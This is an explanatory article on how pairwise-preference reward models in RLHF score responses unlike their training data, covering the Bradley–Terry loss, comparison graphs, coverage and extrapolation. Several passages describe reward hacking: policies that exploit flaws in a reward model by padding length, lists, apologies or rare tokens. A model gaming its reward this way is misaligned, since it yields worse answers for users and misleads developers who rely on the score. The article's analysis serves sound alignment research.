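# How reward models trained on pairwise preferences score responses unlike their training data

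## What a reward model learns from pairs of responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should reflect how good people would find the response. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train the language models that write the chatbots' text, making high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the feedback usually compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, rather than giving each a number. The reward model has to learn from many thousands of these comparisons how to score any single response.

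The preference data covers only the responses that somebody compared. Optimization against the reward model can then steer a language model toward any text that scores well, some of which may look nothing like those responses.

### From prompts to preference pairs

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on human-written demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that politeness or a good tone has no single correct demonstration, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons. In the standard recipe, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) summarizes, they sample prompts, have the fine-tuned model generate two answers to each, and ask annotators which answer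 they prefer. Two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, form a preference pair.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The label records only that GPT-4's answer was preferred. That answer gave a different name, but it was also much longer and more cautious, and a reward model cannot determine from this pair alone which difference decided the comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a lack of causal information in each sample, so training has to recover the reasons statistically from patterns across many similar pairs.

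Many developers now have a general-purpose language model, rather than a person, label which response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also lists expert raters and automatic task checkers as sources of labels. According to the book, labels become noisy and expensive when the two responses are too similar.

### The Bradley–Terry model

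To get from verdicts to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce verdicts. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also serves for ranking sports teams. The chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

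Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed underlying value, each annotator misjudges that value by some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is a slightly different formula, the Thurstone model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, which doesn't require human values to be single numbers.

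Training then adjusts the network to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, by minimizing this loss over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability σ(1), about 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model is larger. If the difference were 3, the predicted chance of A winning would be 95%, and the loss would be only 0.05 if the annotator chose A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.2, because the prediction and the loss depend only on the difference.

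A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its internal representation (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and uses them to compute probabilities for the next token, a word or word fragment. A reward model uses them to compute a score, typically as a weighted sum. If developers froze the representation and trained only the weights of that sum, they would be doing logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' representations. In practice they train the whole network together. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model. The developers put a linear predictor on its last hidden layer and trained it on human preference pairs for a single pass, which worked better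 than the longer training they tried.

The representation matters more than it may seem to, because the comparisons are so sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. The Arena data they cite had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model was compared over 26,000 times on average, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modeling, the items being compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, which is too few to estimate N separate scores, since that takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

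A reward model can score responses nobody has compared because it computes every score from features that responses share. Training on one pair therefore shifts the scores of many other responses. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team from its budget and players. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions about the true scores, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. Their guarantee covers only the average error, which can be small even when errors on unusual responses are large.

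### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that developers optimize for high scores. The reference policy is the same model before optimization, normally after supervised fine-tuning. Developers measure how far the policy has moved from this starting point.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use the score. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights. With n = 1 it is ordinary sampling, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores among responses the model would already write.

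Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights so that responses with higher scores become likelier. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, toward whatever flaws the reward model has. Developers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

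$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a single response is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. If β = 0.1 and optimization has made a response 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69 points of score. A response that gains a full point still has a net gain, so the penalty discourages drift from the reference policy but does not prevent it.

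### Scores, accuracy and true quality

Users of reward models ultimately care about true quality, meaning what people would prefer if they inspected the responses fully, rather than the score itself. True quality is expensive to measure, so researchers often substitute a "gold" evaluator, usually a larger model whose verdicts are treated as correct in the experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative writing, the gold evaluator agreed with readers' votes on 79% of unseen story pairs. The study cautions that this figure applies to stories from the original dataset and does not establish how often people would agree with the evaluator about what a policy writes after optimization.

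That 79% is held-out pair accuracy, the most common measure of reward models. It is the share of unseen preference pairs, drawn the same way as the training pairs, that the model orders correctly. Guessing gives 50%. In the same study, an off-the-shelf judge matched the gold evaluator's choice 60.0% of the time, and the best training recipe reached 83.2%. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench work in much the same way, though their pairs may not resemble the tested model's training data. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) notes that they test whether a reward model ranks a given good response above a given bad one. Both responses are chosen in advance, and not by the policy.

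Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the score while true quality falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples: policies that become verbose and confident without becoming more helpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of reward-model training gave those tokens high scores. It distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

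The distinction holds for the policy. But the reward model is also fitted to data, and when optimization produces new kinds of responses, part of the problem may be an ordinary failure of the reward model to generalize. It has to extrapolate to score responses outside the range of its training comparisons. It always returns a score, and the score alone doesn't indicate whether any comparison supports it.

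### Who still trains against pairwise scores

In February 2026, *Open Rubric System* still described scalar reward models (those that output one number) as the standard in RLHF, but recent technical reports suggest a narrower role. The clearest current example is Amazon's Rufus-Air. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe taking an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages of training. In the last stage, they optimized it against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model less than a tenth its size. They put this stage last to limit how long the policy was optimized against a reward it could easily game, and they call Bradley–Terry scores "unbounded and noisy".

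The stage raised the win rate on the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0%, though the judge was another language model. With the more varied and complex prompts from HelpSteer3, the score rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attributed this to the reward model's inability to score responses to such prompts reliably, and chose simpler ones.

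For tasks with checkable answers, developers have mostly moved to verifiable rewards, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Rufus-Air uses these in its early stages. For open-ended tasks, which have no such check, two substitutes for the pairwise score have become more common. With a rubric, a language model grades the response on explicit quality criteria one by one, and the grades are combined into a single reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict.

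NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, from December 2025, used the 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model described above. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaced it with a generative model that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then rates and ranks them. NVIDIA's reason, given in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with citations to three earlier papers, is that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and so lower the risk that the policy exploits them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For hard-to-check tasks, it uses rubric-guided data, and the policy network itself acts as the judge.

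Others mix methods. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, combines fixed rules, generative judges and learned "outcome reward models", which its developers consider efficient and low in variance but more open to exploitation. They don't make clear whether those outcome models are trained on preference pairs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) scores open-ended responses with a generative judge that compares each one with a fixed reference response, and its training still uses preference pairs and a loss much like the Bradley–Terry one. A reward model can therefore be trained on preference pairs without outputting a single number. All these reports come from developers that release their models' weights, so they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use internally.

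Rubrics and generative judges can fail too. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests whether generated rubrics reward dishonest answers to unanswerable questions. Pairwise scores have a different problem, because their meaning comes from the comparisons annotators made. In the worked example, a score one point higher meant that annotators would choose that response about 73% of the time. That interpretation may not hold for a response unlike any they compared.

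## What comparisons determine and what they leave open

Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores. The score of an unfamiliar response is therefore meaningful only if the data connect it to the scores of other responses, through a chain of comparisons or shared features. For some pairs of responses, this connection narrows the difference in scores to a small range, but where it is missing, any difference fits the data equally well.

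### The score has no zero

If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the altered score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt x. They show that r and r′ have the same Bradley–Terry loss, the same pair accuracy and the same ranking within every prompt. Training on these pairs therefore cannot favor one choice of c over another.

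Statisticians who fit the Bradley–Terry model to a fixed list of items choose the zero point of the scores by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe the two usual choices: making all the scores sum to zero, or giving one reference item a score of zero. The choice doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it does affect the error bars on the scores, and uncertainty about a poorly chosen reference item can carry over to all the other scores.

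Much of RLHF doesn't depend on c(x), the constant that can be added to every score for a prompt x without changing the loss. Best-of-n picks the same response whatever the constant is. Under the KL-penalized objective, c(x) shifts every policy's average score on that prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The constant does matter when developers use scores to filter a dataset that spans many prompts, because the loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

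In practice, the free constant carries some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of all responses. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other generated responses to the same prompt, which keeps the ranking within each prompt but removes most of the prompt's constant. With these adjusted scores, the selected responses were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairs, whose training loss left the constant completely free. Presumably some of the features that distinguish good from bad answers within a prompt also vary between prompts, and the network gives them the same weights in both cases.

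On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six models' scores, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. The contrast is hard to interpret because the two datasets differ in their raters and in where the responses came from. Still, it suggests that an offset that was useful on one dataset may not be useful on another.

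### Chains of comparisons

The data can determine the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If a dataset compares poems with poems and programs with programs, but never a poem with a program, no chain connects the two groups. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, uses this example to argue that the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Adding 50 points to every poem's score would not change any prediction about an observed pair. The per-prompt constant arises in the same way, because when responses are compared only within prompts, no chain connects responses to different prompts.

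Comparisons must link two responses to determine a finite gap between their scores, but a link isn't always enough. Suppose annotators compared A with B twice and each won once, and the same happened with C and D. No comparison links the two pairs, so any gap between A and C fits equally well. If A then beats C in one comparison, raising the scores of A and B together relative to C and D always improves the fit, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If D also beats B in another comparison, the gap becomes finite.

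The mathematician Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite scores in 1957. As Butler and Whelan (2000) restate it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the fitted scores are all finite if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. A split with no comparisons across it also violates the condition. Butler and Whelan also show that when the condition fails, the fitted probability that A beats C depends on the chains of wins between them. If one chain leads from A to C and another leads back, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from A to C, it is exactly 1. If no chain leads either way, they call it "arbitrary" because every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

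A gap can be finite but still poorly determined. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, measure how poorly by treating the graph as an electrical circuit. Each line is a wire whose conductance is the number of comparisons along it, so 25 comparisons give a resistance of 1/25, or 0.04. Resistances along a route add. If the only route from A to E passes through B, C and D, with 25 comparisons on each of the four links, the effective resistance between A and E is 4/25, or 0.16. Alternative routes lower it. Another 25 comparisons directly between A and E would reduce it to 1/(25 + 6.25), or 0.032. If no route connects A and E, the resistance is infinite.

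The typical error in the estimated gap grows with the square root of the resistance. For evenly matched responses, the standard error is about twice that square root, so 0.4 for a single direct link of 25 comparisons and 0.8 for the chain of four. An error of 0.8 is enough to turn a true win probability of 50% into an estimate of 69%. Han and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all pairs at once:

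$$\left|(\hat{u}_i - \hat{u}_j) - (u_i^* - u_j^*)\right| \lesssim \sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

Here û and u* are the estimated and true scores, R_ij is the effective resistance between items i and j, and n is the number of items. The spectral gap, λ₂, measures how well connected the whole graph is, and it is small if the graph has a bottleneck. ≲ hides a constant factor. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, the comparisons are independent, the true scores are bounded, and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)² as n increases. The four-link chain is too small and too thinly connected for the theorem to apply. Its standard error comes from the older calculation, which adds the variances of independent links.

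How developers choose pairs also changes the graph. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies datasets in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. If the other response is an independent sample, the graph approaches a star as N grows, with every line running to the best response. If the other response is the worst one, the graph approaches a single line between best and worst. In both cases, the dataset rarely compares responses of middling quality with each other, so it gives a reward model little evidence about their order.

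Reward-model data form a much less connected graph than any of these. As Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the graph consists of thousands of separate lines, each joining one winner to one loser. If every response had its own free score, fitting the data would push each winner infinitely far above its loser, and nothing would relate the scores in one pair to those in another. A reward model can do more than this only by using features that responses share.

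### From graphs to features

In the simplest case, the features are frozen and the score is a weighted sum, θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the response's list of d features and θ is the list of weights. A comparison between two responses then depends only on θ·(φ(winner) − φ(loser)). Any feature that both responses have equally cancels out.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a minimal example. One response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so even a million comparisons of them would give information only about the second weight. The weights (0, 1), (5, 1) and (−5, 1) all predict the same result for this pair. Suppose a policy then writes a response with features (3, 0). Its score would be equal to that of the (1, 0) response under the first set of weights, 10 points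 higher under the second and 10 points lower under the third.

To extend this to a whole dataset, let z_i be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i. The matrix that replaces the graph is the covariance of these differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

In this section's remaining formulas n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

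$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

where θ* is the true list of weights, B is an assumed limit on its length, C is a constant and λ is a small positive number that keeps the formula usable when Σ has no inverse. (γ depends on the range of scores and comes up again below.) The left side looks forbidding, but when λ = 0 its square is just the average squared error in the predicted gap over the training comparisons. The lemma therefore guarantees that the model gets the gaps right, on average, for pairs like those it trained on. It controls an error in the weights to the extent that the compared responses differed along it.

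If no two compared responses differed in some direction, Σ is zero in that direction, and only λ limits the error there on the left side of the lemma's inequality. Even as n grows with more comparisons of the same kind, the lemma's bound on that error is no better than a multiple of B, which was already an assumption.

The same matrix gives an exact measure of how well a response is anchored. Let Δ be the difference between its features and those of a reference response. The possible error in the estimated gap between them is at most the lemma's bound multiplied by

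$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta}$$

In the two-response example, measuring the (1, 1) response from zero makes this number grow without limit as λ shrinks, while measuring it from the (1, 0) response keeps the number from exceeding 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that more responses count as covered. In this linear setting, a new response has an anchor when its difference from some familiar response is a combination of the differences between responses that annotators compared.

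The graph is the special case in which each response has only one feature, which no other response shares. Σ is then the graph's Laplacian matrix divided by n, and the expression under the square root, with λ = 0, is n times the effective resistance. When responses share features, a comparison between two answers about cooking can help determine the difference in score between two answers about tax law.

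Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Neither holds for a real reward model, which adjusts its features during training. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the linear assumption. They consider any two score functions, f and g, that a given type of model could represent, and compute

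$$\frac{\text{average squared disagreement about gaps in the training comparisons}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ among test responses to the same prompt}}$$

The smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs is the connectivity of the training data to the test responses. When it is close to zero, two models can agree almost perfectly on the training comparisons and still rank the test responses differently. For separate scores, the connectivity is the graph's spectral gap, and for weighted sums it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ.

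In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues also trained four linear reward models on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following responses. The margin is the average gap between the two scores in a pair.

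| Training data | Connectivity to the test set (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test set and the lowest accuracy. But PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and SHP had the highest connectivity without the highest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute SHP's result to its smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and the test labels came from another reward model. The experiment does show that one can compute coverage on real data.

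Poor coverage can also persist as a dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted score earns at least 0.1 points less true reward on average than the best choice, however many comparisons the model is trained on. In the same problem, a pessimistic rule, which lowers the scores of poorly covered responses, approaches the best choice as comparisons are added.

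### Saturated labels

Even when annotators compare two responses directly, the label records which one they preferred but not by how much. The gap between the two scores has to be estimated from how often the weaker response wins, which is very rare when the gap is large. If the true gap is 5, the weaker response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000.

If the better response wins 100 comparisons out of 100, the result hardly distinguishes a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. This outcome is nearly certain with a gap of 10, but it still has a probability of 51% with a gap of 5. Labeling errors make large gaps even harder to tell apart. If annotators press the wrong button in 1% of cases, the observed win rate levels off at about 99% as the true gap grows, which corresponds to a gap of only 4.6.

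The slope of the logistic curve measures this loss of information. It is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so about 38 comparisons at a gap of 5 provide as much information about the gap as one comparison between equals. At a gap of 10, it takes about 5,500. Han and colleagues multiply each link's conductance by this slope to calculate the exact variance, so 25 lopsided comparisons form a much weaker link than 25 close ones. In Zhu and colleagues' lemma, γ is the slope at the largest score the model's assumptions allow. Raising that limit from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by roughly 875, although this is a worst-case calculation and typical data should need fewer.

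Policy optimization depends on the size of the gap between two responses' scores. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by e^(gap/β). If β = 1, a gap of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and a gap of 10 by about 22,026.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but that order can depend on how many points the reward model gives for each feature. If annotators almost always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one of the same length, the data could fit a correctness bonus of either 5 or 10 points. If a very long answer gets 7 points for its length, a long incorrect answer beats a short correct one when the correctness bonus is 5 and loses when it is 10. Comparisons between answers of equal length can't settle which bonus is right, but a few direct comparisons between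 long incorrect answers and short correct ones could.

Annotators could also record how strongly they prefer one response to another, which would supply some of the missing information about the size of the difference, but the scores would still have no fixed zero point. *ResponseRank* notes that even exact preference strengths determine utilities only up to a shared constant.

### Three meanings of "support"

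Researchers often describe an unfamiliar response as outside the support of the training data. The phrase can mean several things, with different consequences.

In the narrowest sense, support is the set of responses that annotators saw. Pukdee and colleagues show how strictly the theory relies on it. When the preferences behind the data fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best possible fit recovers the correct preference probabilities for almost every pair that the data-collection process can produce, and there is no guarantee for other pairs. If the process draws winners and losers independently for each prompt, the fitted score also has a simple form:

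$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of drawing y as a winner, and the denominator is the probability of drawing it as a loser. The ratio is 0/0 for a response that never occurs as either. This definition is too strict for language models. Almost every response longer than a few words is a new string, even if it is a harmless paraphrase of a training example, and reward models often score paraphrases sensibly because the paraphrases share features with the original.

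Support can also mean the directions that the compared differences span. This definition allows for paraphrases, but it can easily be too broad. With 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, there will probably be at least a slight difference in every direction, so everything counts as supported. Suppose 1,000 closely matched pairs all differ by one unit in length, and only 10 of them also differ by one unit in the number of citations, with no correlation between the two. The data span both directions, but the standard error is about 0.06 for the weight on length and 0.63 for the weight on citations. If a policy then adds five units of citations to a response, the error in the response's score is around 3 points, enough to overturn most comparisons.

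The third sense comes from probability theory, where the support of a distribution is, roughly, everything it gives positive probability. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so any string the model can represent has some probability unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, so it is formally in the support of the data-generating model but far too unlikely to appear in a dataset.

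Coverage is the more useful notion because it is a matter of degree. The anchoring measure above gives the coverage of a single response, and Zhu and colleagues extend it to a policy by applying the same formula to the policy's average features minus a reference. A small value means that annotators often compared responses that differed in the ways the policy now differs from the reference. But if the features used in the calculation miss a difference that matters to people, the value can be small even for a kind of response that nobody has judged.

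### Pairs and absolute ratings

Models trained on ratings of individual responses share the most serious part of this problem. Suppose developers collect ratings from 0 to 4 and train a model to predict them. If no rated response had more than three citations, the model still has to extrapolate to score a response with thirty. Every learned score has to extrapolate along features that barely varied in its training data, whatever the label format.

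Ratings determine some things that pairwise comparisons leave open. In the two-response example, a rating of the (1, 0) response gives the first weight and a rating of the (1, 1) response gives the sum of the two weights, so together they determine both. A comparison gives no information about the value of what the two responses share, and responses to one prompt tend to share a lot, such as the topic, the language and often the model that wrote them.

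Training on ratings also removes the free constant, because the regression loss penalizes any offset that moves a prompt's scores away from its average rating. The loss penalizes overshooting too. If people rated a response 4 and the model predicts 10, the squared error is 36. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, which can drive weights upward when a feature predicts every training label. However, the rating scale's maximum limits only the training targets. Unless developers also bound the model's output, a regression model can still give an unfamiliar response a score above that maximum, such as 10.

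Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of the prompt's average rating. They trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses to each prompt. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating. The other learned only the differences, so, as in a pairwise model, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would make no difference to its training. They then used each version's scores to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 held-out prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected using the version that learned the averages had human ratings 0.118 points higher, although that version ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). So the averages added information that accuracy on pairs didn't reflect. But the held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment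 doesn't test whether ratings help with unfamiliar kinds of response.

Developers could get part of this benefit without ratings by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and their analysis favors mixing prompts. Comparisons across prompts connect parts of the comparison graph that would otherwise stay separate, and they expose differences in topic or language that cancel within a prompt. They may also be harder to judge, since an annotator might have to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program. Mixing prompts also won't reveal how people feel about a response with thirty citations if none of the compared responses has that many.

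## Why a score can keep rising along a weakly predictive feature

When the training comparisons don't determine a response's score, the score depends on how the reward model extrapolates from what it learned. A feature that only slightly predicts which response wins can dominate the score, because a policy can produce far more of it than any training response contained.

Take an invented example in which every training response has between 0 and 3 list items. Annotators like lists a little. If two responses are otherwise equally good and one has an extra item, it wins 57% of the time instead of 50%. The responses also vary in quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and matters much more. With equal numbers of items, the best possible response beats the worst one 88% of the time. If a reward model computes its score as a weighted sum and has enough comparisons, training will lead to roughly

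$$r = 2q + 0.28\,n$$

where q is quality and n is the number of list items. The weight on lists is ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, and a weight of 2 on quality gives the 88%.

The model is sensible within the data, where lists have at most three items and add at most 0.85 points, less than half of what quality can add. But a policy can write longer lists, while quality can't go above 1. Eight items add more than the whole range of quality, and forty add 11.3 points. The model predicts that the worst possible response with 40 items would lose to the best response without a list only about once in 11,000 comparisons.

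Real reward models pick up features like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then kept producing apologies, and its training collapsed. Length is a more common case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between length and score for a Bradley–Terry model on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 0.123 for its proposed alternative. Longer answers can be better, so a correlation of this size isn't necessarily an error, but a policy can very easily add length.

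### Three curves that fit the same data

The figure of 11.3 points depends on the assumption that the fortieth item is worth as much as the first, which we can't check using the training data. Suppose three reward models give quality the same weight and add 0.28 points for each item up to the third. After the third item, one model keeps adding 0.28 per item, another adds nothing, and the last subtracts 0.28 per item.

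| List items | Points if the curve keeps rising | Points if it flattens | Points if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.85 | −1.1 |
| 40 | 11.3 | 0.85 | −9.6 |

All three models make the same prediction for every training pair, so more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The falling curve probably matches people's preferences, since few questions need 40 bullet points, but the training data doesn't include their judgments of such responses.

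The architecture and the training procedure therefore determine which curve the model learns. A weighted sum of q and n can produce only the rising curve, but a neural network can also produce the flat or falling one. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one such unit computes max(0, n − 3), and the network adds v times its output to the score. Then v = 0 gives the rising curve, v = −0.28 the flat one and v = −0.56 the falling one.

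But this unit outputs zero for every training response, so the loss doesn't depend on v, and gradient descent leaves v at its initial value, normally a small random number. If developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, v drifts toward zero. Either way, the network ends up near the rising curve, even though the training data provides no evidence for it.

### Fixed weights and growing weights

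In the list example, the weight stays at 0.28 and the score gets large because the feature does. Scores can also get large because the weight keeps growing during training. People sometimes confuse these two problems, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

The weight of 0.28 is stable because the annotators' verdicts conflict. For pairs that differ by one item, the average loss is 0.683 at a weight of 0.28 and 0.743 at a weight of 1, where the model would be too confident about the 43% of pairs in which the response with fewer items won. Longer training and more data only bring the weight closer to 0.28.

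Now suppose the response with more items won every time. The loss then keeps falling as the weight grows, from 0.0067 at a weight of 5 to 0.00005 at 10, so no finite weight is best. Data are called separable when some set of weights orders every pair correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation for logistic regression, which is what training a Bradley–Terry model on frozen features amounts to. After t steps, the weights are

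$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that scores every winner at least one point above its loser. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. If the responses in every pair differ only by one list item, ŵ is 1, so the weight on lists keeps growing slowly without limit, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of steps.

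A feature that predicts 57% of verdicts can't separate the data by itself, but many features together often can. If there are at least as many features as pairs, and no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights will fit whatever labels the pairs have, including mistaken ones. With 4,096 frozen features, this is guaranteed only up to about 4,096 pairs, but a network that also trains its features has much more freedom to fit the labels.

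Once the data are separable, the weight on lists no longer has to reflect the 57%. Soudry and colleagues show that late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs whose winners have the smallest leads, so the weight on lists depends on what it takes to order those few pairs. Some weights can also diverge when the data aren't fully separable, as when one-sided results violate Ford's condition for finite scores.

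Growing weights are in one way the milder problem. In the theorem, the direction of the weight vector converges, so eventually all the weights grow in proportion and only the scale of the scores changes. If every score doubles, best-of-n still picks the same response. Under a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so developers can compensate by doubling β. But if the reward model scores a bad answer with 40 list items above a good short one, rescaling can't fix the error because it doesn't change the ranking.

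Growing weights are also easier to prevent. Developers can stop after a single pass through the data, as NVIDIA did for the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, or penalize large weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, in which predicted probabilities converge to 1, and adds a penalty that gives each pair's loss a unique, finite optimum. It claims that this is guaranteed to prevent over-optimization. That seems too strong, because the penalty limits the gaps between scores on training pairs, which were already modest in the list example.

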